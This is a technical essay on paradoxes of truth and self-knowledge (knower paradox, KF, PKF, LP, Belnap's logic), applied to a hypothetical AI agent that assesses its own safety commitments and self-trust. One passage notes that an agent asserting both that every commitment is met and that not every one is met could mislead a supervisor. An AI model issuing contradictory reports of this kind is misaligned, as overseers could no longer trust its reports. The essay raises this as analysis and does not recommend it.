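Most logics of knowledge and belief avoid these problems by treating "knows" as an operator, a word like "not" that attaches to a sentence rather than to the sentence's code. The diagonal lemma then doesn't apply to "knows". But an operator cannot attach to a variable, so the agent cannot say "everything my successor believes is true". Nicolai and Stern (2021) use such sentences in *Modes of Truth* to argue that truth, knowledge and belief should be treated alike. They also warn that combining such notions can produce paradoxes that none of them produces alone.

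Bolander chose predicates for the same reason and showed how easily an ordinary sentence can then produce an unintended paradox, as in the Jones and Nixon example. A user asks a robot to put a striped block on a dotted one, but the robot has no information about the striped block. It should notice this and ask, so it records "I know no sentence about the striped block". A sentence is about the block if it contains the block's name, so the recorded sentence is itself about the block. If the robot knows this sentence, then by the truth principle the sentence is true, and so the robot does not know it.

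Ideally, an agent's knowledge of itself would be correct and complete. Bolander, in *Restricted truth predicates in first-order logic*, points out that building such an agent in classical logic is equivalent to having every instance of Tarski's schema. Correctness gives KS → S and completeness gives S → KS, so K behaves exactly like a truth predicate. Correct and complete self-knowledge is therefore impossible even for an agent that doesn't know everything about the world, because κ concerns only the agent's own knowledge.

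Bolander keeps classical logic and the principles, but applies the principles only to certain sentences. Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque had shown in 1988 that Montague's and Thomason's combinations are both consistent for what they called regular sentences, in which "know" applies only to quoted sentences and never to a variable. But this restriction gives up most of what made predicates attractive. Bolander proved that the whole of Tarski's schema is consistent when restricted to sentences in which the predicate never applies to a variable inside a negation. This allows "everything on this list is met" but excludes "nothing on that list is met". The restriction can't be loosened much, because adding even one sentence of the form "everything either is A or is not true" leads to a contradiction with some otherwise consistent theory.

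This rule excludes only D among the commitments on the agent's list, but the remaining axioms constrain D too little. Suppose the log is clean and the predicate "met" applies to all five commitments. Then A, B, C and E are true, and the schema holds for each of them. D is false even though the predicate applies to it. This is consistent with the axioms because they leave D out. So E can be true, and the agent can record that every commitment is met, even though D is not met.

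Bolander's thesis also allows some negated cases. A "protected" sentence may generalize over what the agent knows or does not know, as long as a condition first limits the generalization to regular sentences. All seven principles are consistent for protected sentences. For example, the robot can say that it knows no simple fact about the striped block. A simple fact is an atomic sentence, or the negation of one, that does not mention knowledge. The limit to simple facts is needed because the robot does know that the block either is or is not on the floor. An agent can also say that it knows every commitment on a list that contains only A and B, as long as B quotes A. If B instead refers to A by a description such as "the first commitment", B is no longer regular and the claim about the list is no longer protected. In effect there are two levels, as at the bottom of Tarski's hierarchy.

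### Knowledge and belief with gaps

Kripke's construction can be extended to belief by adding possible worlds, the different ways things might be for all the agent can tell. *Truth and Subjunctive Theories of Knowledge* (Stern 2021) gives suitable rules. Each world has its own extension for "true". "The agent believes S" is true at a world if S is true in every world the agent considers possible there, false if S is false in at least one, and otherwise undefined. These rules also give a belief predicate, because "the agent believes x" can mean "the agent believes that x is true". For knowledge, the actual world must also always be among those the agent considers possible.

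The rounds proceed as before, starting with empty sets at every world. Filling a gap in one world never changes a truth value already assigned in another, so the procedure is monotone and has a least fixed point. If the log is clean in every world the agent considers possible, "the agent believes A" becomes true. If the log has a deletion in at least one of those worlds, the sentence becomes false. κ has no truth value in any world.

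The gap stops the knower paradox at line 2. When κ is undefined, "if the agent knows κ, then κ" is also undefined, so it can no longer serve as an axiom. The agent may still infer S from an established KS, but it may not suppose Kκ, derive a contradiction and conclude ¬Kκ.

The gaps leave the agent unable to know some facts about its own knowledge. Someone looking at the fixed point from outside can see that κ is not true in all the agent's possible worlds, so the agent does not know κ. But "the agent does not know κ" has no truth value in the agent's own language, so the agent cannot know it. Negative introspection therefore fails exactly where the agent's knowledge has gaps. The agent also cannot know the general claim "everything I know is true", which is undefined just as "every true sentence is true" is.

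Gaps can also help prove a classical theory consistent. Bolander draws an arrow from each sentence to the sentences on which its truth value depends, and proves that a sentence gets a truth value in the least fixed point if no infinite path of arrows starts from it. κ lies on a loop, which is an infinite path because it can be followed forever. If the principles cover only sentences that create no infinite path, the fixed point has no gaps and is an ordinary classical model, which is how Bolander proves his restrictions consistent.

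Two other repairs keep classical logic without restricting the sentences. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) keeps truth but weakens the agent's knowledge of it, which means giving up necessitation, so the argument stops at line 5. Gorbow keeps necessitation and replaces the schema KS → S with a single axiom, "everything known is true", using a separate truth predicate. In his system, one may infer S from a proof that S is true, and infer that S is true from a proof of S, but merely supposing either one does not permit the inference. Supposing Kκ therefore yields that κ is true, but not κ itself. This suits an agent that affirms its own truthfulness in one sentence, because a Kleene fixed point leaves that sentence undefined.

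The possible-worlds construction does not work for some ideas of knowledge. Many philosophers hold that a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been wrong, meaning that it is also true in the most similar situations where the agent holds it. An agent with high standards might want its safety judgements to pass this test. But Stern notes that the rule is not monotone, because a later round can give the agent a new belief in some similar situation, and if that belief is false there, the agent loses knowledge it had before. Stern proposed another way to reach a fixed point but withdrew the paper because one of its definitions was faulty.

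### Does giving up introspection help?

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) argues that the usual logics of knowledge and belief break down for any agent that can form self-referential sentences. He rejects the possible defence that an operator cannot express such sentences, because people reason about them all the time and game theorists already use one when they define common knowledge of S as "S, and everybody knows this sentence".

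S4, S5 and KD45 all have closure and necessitation. S4, a logic of knowledge, adds truth and positive introspection. S5 adds truth and negative introspection, which together imply positive introspection. KD45, the standard logic of belief, adds consistency and both kinds of introspection. Ahrenbach repeats Löb's proof with "knows" in place of "provable" and concludes that if the agent knows that its knowing S implies S, it knows S. In S4 and S5, the agent knows this implication for every S because of truth and necessitation, so it knows every sentence. In KD45, the agent believes that it believes no contradiction because of consistency and necessitation, and it follows, as in Gödel's second theorem, that it does believe one. These derivations are correct.

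He then drops positive and negative introspection for both knowledge and belief, and replaces them with a weaker link between the two. In one version, the agent believes S only if it does not believe that it fails to know S; in the other, only if it does not *know* that it fails to know S. Löb's theorem is no longer derivable in either version.

But both repaired logics keep truth and necessitation for knowledge. The five-line knower paradox derives a contradiction from these principles without using introspection, so both logics are inconsistent once the language contains κ. Ahrenbach's models do not show this inconsistency because they contain no self-referential sentences. One of them includes a world in which the agent considers only that world possible. There the agent believes a sentence exactly if it is true, so "I do not believe this" would be true if and only if it was false. Giving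 up introspection therefore does not resolve the paradox for knowledge. The agent has to weaken truth or necessitation, as Gorbow and *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* do, or let them fail for some sentences.

The diagnosis is better for belief. Closure, consistency and necessitation are compatible with self-reference if positive introspection is dropped, because the truth predicate in Gorbow's system satisfies all three.

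### An agent that can read its own source code

A machine that treats "know" as an operator can still face the knower paradox if it knows its own program. Suppose a program lists exactly what the machine knows, and the machine knows both which program this is and that everything it knows is true. Gödel's sentence G for this program is equivalent to "the program never lists G". The machine can reason that if it knew G, the program would list G and G would be false, but everything it knows is true. So it does not know G, the program never lists G, and G is true. Having proved G, the machine knows it. The program therefore lists G, which makes G false, and the machine knows a falsehood.

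William Reinhardt conjectured that a truthful machine could know that it is truthful and that it has *some* program, provided it did not know which. Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000. In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2013) proved that a truthful machine can know exactly which program it is if it does not know that it is truthful. He starts with a list of theories, where theory number n contains arithmetic, some principles of knowledge and the axiom that program n lists whatever the machine knows. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that for some n, program n lists the consequences of theory n. A machine that knows exactly those consequences is right about its own code. Everything it knows is true, but it does not know "if I know S, then S" for every S.

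Alexander (2013), in *Fast-collapsing theories*, shows that building such a machine and then telling it that it is truthful works if the machine's knowledge is "generic", a technical condition that knowledge of having some program satisfies. But if the machine knows its exact program, telling it that it is truthful adds to what it knows. The old program then no longer lists everything the machine knows, so its belief about its own code becomes false.

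If an agent reads its source file and accepts that the file generates exactly what it knows, it can work out that it would approve a given plan, but it cannot know in general that the plans it would approve are safe. To know that its approvals are sound, it must remain unsure whether the file is its actual program. Truth-value gaps do not help, because "The program never lists G" is an ordinary statement of arithmetic that is true or false however "know" is defined. However, the results assume an idealised machine that knows every consequence of what it knows and is never wrong. A real agent could accept some risk of error and claim only that its approvals are usually right.

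Two agents also cannot avoid this limit by vouching for each other. Suppose each knows both programs and knows that the other is truthful. The first can check that the second's program lists "if the first agent knows S, then S". Since it knows the second is truthful, it can conclude that it is truthful itself, which its knowledge of its own code rules out. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) shows that each theory in a family of true theories can include statements of the code of every other and of the truth of those below it in an ordering, provided that the ordering has no endless descent. If the ordering has an endless descent and the theories also include some basic facts about computable ordinals, no such family exists.

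## What can an agent prove with a predicate that has gaps?

A fixed point gives every sentence its status, but an agent cannot look the statuses up, because no program can list even the truths of the least fixed point. The agent needs axioms and rules of inference that are correct for every fixed point. Two systems provide them. Solomon Feferman's KF (for "Kripke-Feferman") uses classical logic to describe the gaps from the outside. PKF ("Partial Kripke-Feferman"), which Volker Halbach and Leon Horsten published in 2006, uses the partial logic itself. *Supervaluations, truth, and intuitionistic logic* (2025) calls PKF "(arguably) more faithful" to Kripke's theory, but PKF is weaker than KF.

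### Describing gaps in classical logic

KF consists of arithmetic, with induction for statements that contain "met", and axioms that follow Kleene's strong rules:

| Sentence | The sentence is met if and only if |
|---|---|
| S and R | S is met and R is met |
| not (S and R) | "not S" is met or "not R" is met |
| not not S | S is met |
| everything is F | every instance is met |
| not everything is F | the negation of some instance is met |
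| S is met | S is met |
| S is not met | "not S" is met |

Equations and their negations are met if and only if they are true. KF has no axiom that "not S" is met whenever S is not, so both S and "not S" can fail to be met, which is how KF represents a gap. A further axiom, which some versions of KF leave out, rules out a sentence being met together with its negation. An agent that wants gaps but no gluts will include it.

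Because the logic is classical, every sentence is either met or not met, and sentences with gaps count as not met. This has an odd consequence for commitment D. The diagonal lemma constructs D as the sentence "t is not met", where t is a term that refers to D, so the last row of the table applies to it:

1. D ↔ ¬Met(⌜D⌝), by the diagonal lemma.
2. Met(⌜D⌝) → Met(⌜¬D⌝), by the last row of the table.
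3. Met(⌜D⌝) → ¬Met(⌜¬D⌝), by the axiom against gluts.
4. ¬Met(⌜D⌝), from 2 and 3.
5. D, from 1 and 4.

The agent asserts in line 4 that D is not met, then asserts D in line 5. Dropping the axiom against gluts does not help much. Castaldo and Stern (2020) point out in *KF, PKF, and Reinhardt's Program* that KF without this axiom still proves that either D holds and is not met, or D is met and does not hold.

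With the axiom against gluts, KF proves Met(⌜S⌝) → S for every sentence S. The same principle for knowledge leads to the knower paradox when combined with necessitation, the rule that a proof of S yields a proof that S is known. KF avoids the paradox because it lacks this rule for "met". For example, it proves D but not that D is met.

E is the commitment that every commitment on the list is met. Since D is not met, KF also proves "not E", whatever the log contains. When the log is clean, the least fixed point leaves E undefined, so KF cannot prove that "not E" is *met*.

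This problem affects only standards about the agent's own judgements. For any sentence that does not contain "met", KF proves that the sentence is met if and only if it holds, so a proof that an action leaves no deletions in the log is as good as before. But an agent whose standard is to assert only what is met violates that standard by asserting D.

Čulina, in *How to Conquer the Liar and Enthrone the Logical Concept of Truth*, thinks that a common criticism of KF is mistaken. On his account, a language has one meaning but two valuations. The first assigns truth values in the classical way, which fails for the liar. The second describes that failure in ordinary two-valued language. Line 4 then states that the first valuation did not make D true, and D, asserted in the second valuation, states the same thing, so asserting both no longer seems contradictory. But "met" then applies only to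 the first valuation, and the agent has no predicate for the correctness of what it asserts in the second.

### Reasoning inside the partial logic

Feferman chose classical logic because he thought that in the partial logics "nothing like sustained ordinary reasoning can be carried on". PKF tests that opinion. It proves inferences as well as sentences, where an inference "from S, R follows" is correct if R is true whenever S is. Truth in PKF is transparent, and the agent may also infer "'not S' is met" from "S is not met", and vice versa.

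Suppose the agent assumes D. Then D is met, but D is the sentence that D is not met, so the agent has reached a contradiction. A classical reasoner would conclude "not D", but PKF has no rule that allows this inference, because a sentence that cannot be true need not be false. Assuming "not D" also leads to a contradiction, so PKF refutes both assumptions and correctly reaches no verdict on D.

In ordinary reasoning, one proves "if A then B" by assuming A and deriving B. PKF lacks this rule. In PKF, "if A then B" can only mean "not A or B", which is undefined when A and B are both undefined. "If A then A" is therefore undefined whenever A is, so it is no longer a logical law. Castaldo and Stern note that strong Kleene logic has no logical truths at all, though it has many valid inferences. PKF still proves "if A then A" for any A that it can show to have a truth value, which includes every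 sentence of arithmetic.

PKF also cannot prove some generalisations about truth that are theorems of KF. One is "A sentence is met if and only if its double negation is met". The instance for D is undefined at every fixed point that excludes gluts, so the generalisation is undefined there too, and PKF cannot prove it. PKF has only the inferences from "x is met" to "the double negation of x is met" and back.

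### A rule about sub-plans

The difference shows in the simple policy that if a plan is approved, its sub-plans are approved. Suppose each plan comes with a commitment, and the agent approves a plan when its commitment is met. The commitment of a two-step plan is "S and R", where S and R are the commitments of its steps. Suppose plan P has two steps. The first step's commitment is A (tomorrow's log records no deletions), and the second step's is D, because of an accidental cross-reference.

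KF proves the policy. By the first row of the table, "S and R" is met only if both S and R are met, for any S and R. KF also proves that P is not approved, since D is not met.

But suppose the log is clean, and the agent adds the policy to its list of commitments. One instance of the policy is "either P is not approved or its second step is approved". By the table, this instance is met only if "not A", "not D" or D is met. None of these is met, so the instance is not met. The policy is therefore not met either, because a generalisation is met only if all its instances are. So KF proves the policy but, given a clean log, also proves that the policy is not met. An agent that kept only policies it could mark as met would drop this one, even though no plan violates it.

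In PKF the agent can follow the policy in both directions. It can infer "the second step is approved" from "P is approved", and "P is not approved" from "the second step is not approved". But it cannot assert the policy as a sentence about all plans, because the instance for P is undefined. It can still assert the policy for a group of plans once it has established that each one is either approved or not approved. A designer who wanted a successor to follow the policy for all plans would have to build it into the successor as a rule of inference, because PKF cannot prove the sentence that states it.

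Plans with many layers of sub-plans cause no further difficulty, because PKF can use ordinary induction to prove from "P is approved" that the sub-plans at every finite depth are approved.

### How much weaker is PKF?

PKF is weaker when the agent needs induction along orderings longer than the natural numbers. An example is the sequence "0 = 0", "'0 = 0' is met" and so on, continued past the finite positions so that each later sentence says all the earlier ones are met. To prove that the sentences are met up to some position, the agent uses transfinite induction, the principle that if a property holds at a position whenever it holds at all earlier positions, then it holds at every position in the ordering.

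For statements that contain "met", KF proves transfinite induction up to every ordinal below ε₀, while PKF proves it only up to ordinals below ω^ω. The ordinal ω² is the length of ω copies of the natural numbers placed end to end, ω³ is the length of ω copies of ω², and ω^ω is the limit of ω, ω², ω³ and so on. The much larger ε₀ is the limit of the sequence ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), ..., in which each term is ω raised to the power of the one before.

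The difference comes from the missing conditional. To extend induction from an ordinal α to ω^α, an agent usually proves an auxiliary statement of the form "if the property holds at every position so far, then it also holds at the next ω^α positions". In KF this is an ordinary statement, so the agent can apply induction to it, and each repetition adds another ω to the tower of exponents. In PKF the conditional may be undefined, so the agent cannot apply induction to it in this way. The agent has to nest ordinary inductions instead, and each nesting raises the exponent by only one, from ω² to ω³, then to ω⁴ and so on.

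Tarski's hierarchy, extended to levels indexed by infinite ordinals, gives another way to compare the strength of KF and PKF. KF proves the same arithmetical sentences as the hierarchy with a level for every ordinal below ε₀, while PKF proves the same ones as the hierarchy with levels only below ω^ω. So KF proves some sentences that PKF cannot, even among those that do not mention truth. One example is the arithmetical sentence expressing that PKF is consistent.

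Later work traced the difference between PKF and KF to induction rather than to PKF's axioms for truth. According to Castaldo and Stern, Halbach and Carlo Nicolai showed in 2018 that if both systems may use induction only for statements without "met", PKF proves S exactly when KF proves that S is met. Nicolai also showed that both systems can keep full induction if transfinite induction below ε₀ is added to PKF as a new rule. The resulting system, PKF⁺, proves exactly those sentences that KF proves to be met.

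The difference will rarely matter for an agent that judges plans of finite depth. It matters more for an agent that tries to prove in advance that long chains of judgements about judgements are correct.

Hartry Field argued in *The Power of Naive Truth* (2020) that a defender of transparent truth need not accept the weakness. He granted that proof-theoretic strength is a fair test and proposed a natural way to strengthen the partial theories until they match their classical counterparts. He concluded that the strengthened theories are preferable because truth in them stays transparent. This restores the lost arithmetic, but it requires adding new principles to PKF. Strength alone does not restore the conditional, since PKF⁺ is as strong as KF and still cannot prove "if D then D".

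*Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026) studies a stronger version of KF that allows cyclic proofs, in which a line may appeal to a line that depends on it. A condition on the loops keeps these proofs sound. Following a loop forever would mean tracing some claim that a sentence is met back through earlier and earlier rounds of Kripke's construction, which is impossible because the rounds are numbered by ordinals and a sequence of ordinals cannot descend forever. Cyclic KF can prove that the truth-teller C is not met, since C could enter the extension only if it were already there. Ordinary KF cannot prove this, because C is met at some fixed points. Cyclic KF has the same arithmetical theorems as Kripke-Platek set theory with infinity, which is weak for a set theory but far stronger than KF. It lets the agent prove more about the least fixed point, but it does not avoid the liar problem,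 because the diagonal lemma and classical logic are enough to prove that D and "D is met" have opposite truth values.

### Using KF as an instrument

William Reinhardt suggested in the 1980s that one could reason in KF without believing everything it proves. He modelled the idea on David Hilbert's programme, which was meant to justify advanced mathematics as a tool for deriving elementary truths. Reinhardt's agent would reason freely in KF but accept a sentence S only when KF proves that S is *met*. It would then discard D and "not E" but keep everything KF proves about the log, because KF proves a sentence without "met" exactly when it proves that the sentence is met.

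Reinhardt wanted to justify using the discarded sentences by showing that proofs could in principle do without them. He asked whether, whenever KF proves that S is met, there is a proof of this in which KF also proves every line to be met. Halbach and Horsten answered no, because KF's own axioms fail this test. For example, the axiom about double negation is undefined at the fixed points, so any proof that uses it contains a line that the agent should discard. They concluded that Reinhardt's programme fails just as Hilbert's did.

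Castaldo and Stern object that this applies a classical standard to a partial logic. When a logic has more valid inferences than logical truths, one should ask which inferences KF justifies as well as which sentences. They call an inference significant if KF proves that whenever all its premises are true, at least one of its conclusions is true. (Logicians often allow an inference to have several conclusions.) Their main theorem is that KF's significant inferences are exactly those provable in PKF⁺, provided that both systems treat gluts alike. So an agent that reasons in KF and keeps only the significant inferences ends up with what it could have proved in the partial logic.

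Castaldo and Stern also show that every significant inference has a derivation in KF in which each step is a significant inference. This answers the question that Halbach and Horsten raised, but the answer is less impressive than it sounds because of the method. It takes an ordinary KF proof and adds the premises and conclusions of the final inference to every line. Each line is then acceptable because it contains an inference already known to be correct, whatever else it contains. Castaldo and Stern say that the result makes classical reasoning acceptable to the partial logician but does not show that the partial logician can follow it.

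The other open question is whether the agent may use transfinite induction below ε₀, without which PKF⁺ reduces to PKF. Castaldo and Stern think the answer depends on the purpose of the theory of truth. In their view, the induction rule needs its own justification if the theory is to serve as a foundation for mathematics, but there is little reason to withhold it if the agent may use classical mathematics anyway. An agent that wants to judge its commitments may use classical mathematics, so Reinhardt's proposal seems workable for it. The proposal still doesn't let the agent assert the policy about sub-plans as a met commitment, because filtering KF's theorems cannot fill a gap.

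### A conditional for gappy truth

To assert the policy, the agent needs a better "if". *Adequate conditionals and Kripke's theory of truth*, by Johannes Stern, proposes that such an "if" should satisfy the deduction theorem, which says that "if A then B" follows from some premises exactly when B follows from those premises together with A. Curry's paradox, which is related to the argument Löb added to his paper, makes this hard to achieve. Let X be the sentence "If X is met, then 0 = 1". Suppose one can always infer S from "S is met" and the reverse. Then assuming that X is met yields X, and the two together yield 0 = 1. By the deduction theorem, X follows without that assumption, so X is met and 0 = 1.

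The argument uses its assumption twice, as Löb's proof does, and some logicians block the argument by forbidding this reuse. Stern regards reusing assumptions as non-negotiable. If reuse is allowed, either the conditional must fail the test or the truth predicate must not be fully transparent.

Most earlier proposals keep transparency. Field's *Indicative Conditionals, Restricted Quantification, and Naive Truth* adds a conditional meant for ordinary English "if" to Kripke's theory and combines it with a second conditional for claims of the form "All A are B". Agents constantly need such claims, but with Kleene's "or", "all approved plans are safe" is undefined whenever no unsafe plan is approved and at least one has no verdict. *Naïve Truth and the Evidential Conditional* (Iacona and Rossi, 2024) also keeps transparent truth. It uses its conditional to define a predicate for valid arguments,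 which counts an argument as valid when the conditional from its premises to its conclusion is true. Stern objects that most proposals of this kind do not let one assert "if A then B" after deriving B from A.

Stern gives up transparency instead. He evaluates a conditional by considering the admissible extensions of the current interpretation, each of which may fill some gaps and leave others open. "If A then B" is true if B is true in every admissible extension in which A is true. It is false if A is true and B is false. "If A then A" is therefore always true, even when A has no truth value.

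There are still fixed points at which S and "S is met" have the same status for every sentence S. But the two must differ in status in some of the extensions that the conditional considers. For example, "if X then X" is true but "if X is met, then X" is not, so replacing X with "X is met" inside a conditional can change the result. Every instance of Tarski's schema is true for sentences without the new conditional, even for D. "D if and only if not D" is also true, and harmless, because neither D nor "not D" is true in any admissible extension.

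With this conditional, the policy about sub-plans becomes true. In all of Stern's main versions, "S and R" is met if and only if S and R are both met, for all sentences S and R. Since the policy is true at the fixed point, it is also met there. The agent can therefore list the policy as a commitment and mark it as met, which neither KF nor PKF allows when there is a plan like P.

The agent still cannot infer "if not B, then not A" from "if A, then B". The sentence "if D, then 0 = 1" is true because D is not true in any admissible extension, but "if 0 ≠ 1, then not D" is not true, because "not D" is not true in any of them either. Adding this inference would make the logic classical again. The principle "if every instance is met, then the generalisation is met" also does not hold across all the extensions. This is a problem for an agent that checks its successors' verdicts one at a time and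 wants to conclude that a standard covering all of them is met.

A designer must also choose between two principles, because Curry's paradox prevents any version of the predicate from having both. The first is that whenever "if S then R" and S are both met, R is met. The second is that "S is met" is met if and only if S is met.

In practice, the largest shortcoming of Stern's proposal is that it has no axioms for truth, which he leaves to a sequel. He constructs models, and the underlying logic, due to David Nelson, has a complete set of rules. But no set of axioms that a program can list will single out his fixed points, even as a group, although he expects a simpler variant of the construction to do better. Until there are axioms for his version of truth, an agent can prove things about "met" only in KF, PKF or one of their extensions.

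## What if a standard both approves and rejects the same plan?

Theories with gaps leave the liar sentence, commitment D, without a verdict. Dialetheists, who hold that some contradictions are true, accept that D is both true and false. They think logic must change so that one contradiction does not entail every sentence.

Everyday standards can contradict themselves too. *In Contradiction* (Priest, 2006) describes an imaginary traffic law for unmarked junctions that gives any woman priority over any man, and any older driver priority over any younger one. When a 30-year-old woman meets a 40-year-old man, the first clause gives her priority and the second gives it to him, so she both has priority and does not have it. An agent bound by this law would both approve and reject a plan to let her go first. In an ordinary conflict of duties, by contrast, someone might sign one contract to be at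 a certain place at noon and another to stay away. They cannot keep both contracts, but no statement about their duties is both true and false.

A lawyer might object that the law contains an unwritten exception, such as that a later law overrides an earlier one. Priest replies that such conventions do not settle every case, since a legislature may pass both clauses at once and leave no record of what it intended. A judge will then choose between the clauses, but that choice changes the law. Likewise, an agent whose designers gave it no order of precedence writes itself a new standard when it resolves the conflict.

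### The Logic of Paradox

Priest set out a logic for such cases, usually called LP, in *The logic of paradox* (1979). In LP, every sentence is true, false or both. As in Kleene's logic, "not" exchanges truth and falsity, so the negation of a glut is also a glut. "S and R" is true if both parts are true, and false if at least one part is false. "S or R" is true if at least one part is true, and false if both parts are false. The table gives the cases that involve a glut. In it, "true" means "only true" and "false" means "only false".

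| One half | Other half | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | both | both | true |
| false | both | false | both |
| both | both | both | both |

LP uses Kleene's strong table with "both" in place of "undefined", but it changes what the agent may assert. With gaps, the agent may assert only true sentences, which rules out undefined ones. LP also lets it assert gluts, because a sentence that is both true and false is at least true. An inference is valid in LP if its conclusion is at least true whenever all its premises are.

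Classical logic allows the inference from "D and not D" to "the agent may wipe the log". Suppose D is both true and false, and the sentence about wiping the log is only false. In LP, "D and not D" is then also both true and false, so the agent may assert it, but the inference is invalid because its conclusion is only false.

LP still has exactly the logical truths of classical logic. If some assignment of values makes a sentence only false, we can turn it into a classical assignment by changing every glut among the simplest sentences to "only true". The sentence stays only false, because taking a value away from simple sentences never adds one to a compound. So any sentence that fails somewhere in LP also fails somewhere in classical logic. One of the shared truths is "not both D and not D", so a dialetheist asserts both the law of non-contradiction and a counterexample to it.

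### The verdicts on the agent's list

Because the tables match, one can take any of Kripke's fixed points and turn every gap into a glut. S and "S is met" will still have the same status for every S. Applied to the least fixed point, with a clean log, this gives:

| Commitment | With gaps | With gluts | What the agent with gluts asserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | true | A |
| B | true | true | B |
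| C | undefined | both | C, and not C |
| D | undefined | both | D, and not D |
| E | undefined | both | E, and not E |

With gaps, the agent said nothing about E. With gluts, it reports both that every commitment is met and that not every commitment is met. It does not withdraw the first report when it makes the second, so a supervisor who reads only the first will be misled. If the log contains a deletion, A, B and E are only false, and C and D remain gluts.

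But the agent doesn't have to assert E. The largest intrinsic fixed point already makes E false, and if its gaps become gluts, the agent asserts "not E" without asserting E. That is better for a safety report. No fixed point makes E true and not also false while D is on the list, because D is a glut in every fixed point without gaps.

With gluts, every instance of Tarski's schema, "'S' is met if and only if S", is also true for the agent, even the instance for D, though that one is false as well. The resulting theory is inconsistent, as Tarski's theorem requires, but the agent can no longer prove everything from the inconsistency. Lui (2019), in *Expressive Limitations and the Liar's Revenge*, notes that dialetheists disagree about transparency. Jc Beall keeps it, as the fixed point above does. Priest accepts the schema but sees no reason why "S is met" should be false whenever S is a glut,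 since "S is met" might be only true.

### Mirror images that act differently

Restall's *First Degree Entailment, Symmetry and Paradox* describes a precise symmetry between gaps and gluts. An inference from S to R is valid in the logic with only gaps if and only if the inference from "not R" to "not S" is valid in the logic with only gluts. So if there are only gaps, "D and not D" implies everything, but "D or not D" may not be true. If there are only gluts, "D or not D" is always true, but "D and not D" does not imply everything.

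Restall uses the symmetry to answer a puzzle from Terence Parsons. Someone who cannot decide whether D is a gap or a glut asserts neither D nor "not D", and so seems to hold the gap view. Restall looks at what people reject as well as what they accept. A believer in gaps rejects "D and not D", a believer in gluts accepts it, and the undecided person does neither.

The symmetry does not carry over to what an agent does. Suppose a plan's commitment is D, and the agent carries out a plan exactly when it can assert that the commitment is met. With gaps, it can't assert that D is met, so it does nothing. With gluts, it can assert both that D is met and that D is *not* met, so it goes ahead. If the rule is instead to go ahead unless the agent can assert that the commitment is not met, it acts with gaps but not with gluts. Replacing gaps with gluts therefore reverses the agent's behaviour unless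 the designer also changes the rule.

Priest agrees that nobody can both do something and refuse to do it. He treats rejecting S as a different act from accepting "not S", and holds that one cannot accept and reject the same sentence. He also gives examples of acting on a contradiction, such as a lawyer who cites one side of an inconsistent law to win a case in Perth on Monday and the other side to win a case in Sydney on Wednesday. The lawyer can use both sides because there are two cases, but an agent deciding whether to wipe the log makes only one decision, and LP does not determine which verdict should win. A designer can add a program that reads the agent's marks and blocks every plan marked false, even those also marked true. Whether the agent itself can state the condition "true and not also false" without a new paradox is a separate problem.

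### When a rule no longer applies

Gluts also interfere with rules. Recall plan P, whose steps have the commitments A and D. With a clean log, "A and D" is a glut, so P is both approved and not approved. Suppose the agent has the policy "if P is approved, a backup exists", understood as "P is not approved or a backup exists", and suppose there is no backup. The policy is still at least true, because P is not approved. The agent can therefore assert both of these:

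- P is approved.
- P is not approved, or a backup exists.

Yet "a backup exists" is only false. Logicians call the inference from "A" and "not A or B" to "B" the disjunctive syllogism, and it is invalid in LP. If it were valid, a contradiction would again imply everything. From "not D" the agent could infer "not D, or the agent may wipe the log", and from that and D it could infer that it may wipe the log. Kleene's logic keeps the disjunctive syllogism, but "if A then A" is not a logical law there, as it is in LP.

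One remedy is to add a separate "if" that lets the agent infer B from A and "if A then B". Priest does this, but to avoid Curry's paradox he has to give up the step from "if A, then if A then B" to "if A then B". Beall also used such a conditional at first. According to Lui, Beall later came to think the search for one was misguided, because avoiding Curry's paradox makes the theory complicated and philosophically awkward.

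Priest and Beall both defend using the disjunctive syllogism as a default. The two premises do validly imply "either A and not A, or B". Someone who accepts this and rejects "A and not A" should therefore accept B. Priest argues that true contradictions are rare, since people reason this way constantly and seldom go wrong, so one may do so unless there are specific grounds to expect a contradiction. His version of probability theory also gives a bound:

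Pr(B) ≥ Pr(both premises) − Pr(A and not A)

If the premises have a joint probability of 99% and the contradiction has a probability of 1%, B has a probability of at least 98%.

This describes well how people reason about whether a friend is at the bank or the supermarket. It suits an agent that acts only on proof less well, because the purpose of requiring proof was to avoid small risks that accumulate over many decisions. It also doesn't help with P, where the agent has specific grounds to expect a contradiction. A designer could instead make the policy a trigger, so that the agent makes a backup whenever it can assert that P is approved. At worst, the agent makes an unnecessary backup, but a trigger for a dangerous action would also fire when the standard both approves and rejects a plan.

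### Belnap's computer

One can use gluts without believing that any contradiction is true. In 1977 Nuel Belnap proposed a logic for a computer that answers questions using information from several fairly reliable but fallible sources. The computer marks each sentence as reported true, reported false, both or neither. If one monitor reports that file 7 was deleted and another reports that it wasn't, the computer records both reports but does not conclude from the contradiction that file 8 was deleted.

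Compound sentences follow the same rules as before, though one result looks odd at first. If S is marked both true and false and R is marked neither, "S and R" is marked only false, because S is marked false and R is not marked true.

Suppose two monitors disagree about whether tomorrow's log is clean, so A is marked both true and false. If the agent then assigns its verdicts in rounds, as in Kripke's construction, B also becomes both. C and D stay at neither because no source gives any information about them. E is marked false because A is marked false, and it is never marked true because C and D are never marked true. The agent therefore denies that every commitment is met, which is a sensible response to conflicting evidence for a safety standard.

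Logicians call Belnap's system first-degree entailment. Without gluts it is Kleene's logic, and without gaps it is LP. It has the weaknesses of both, since it has no logical truths, like Kleene's logic, and the disjunctive syllogism is invalid in it, as in LP. Belnap's marks describe the state of a database, so further information from a reliable source could give the operator a reason to remove one of them, but more information would not settle D.

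### Arithmetic that vouches for itself

Gluts also affect what an agent can prove about its own reasoning. Gödel's second theorem applies to consistent systems, and Löb's proof repeatedly infers B from "A" and "if A then B". The limits these theorems set may not apply to a system that is inconsistent or whose "if" does not support that inference.

In the 1970s Robert Meyer reformulated arithmetic as R#, a system based on a relevant logic, in which "if A then B" requires a connection between A and B. Weber (2021), in *Relevant Arithmetic and Mathematical Pluralism*, describes Meyer's proof that R# does not prove everything. The proof uses a model with two numbers, 0 and 1, each the successor of the other. Equations that hold when counting this way, such as 0 = 0 and 1 + 1 = 0, are both true and false in the model, while 0 = 1 is only false. Every theorem of R# is true in the model, even if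 it is also false, so 0 = 1 is not a theorem.

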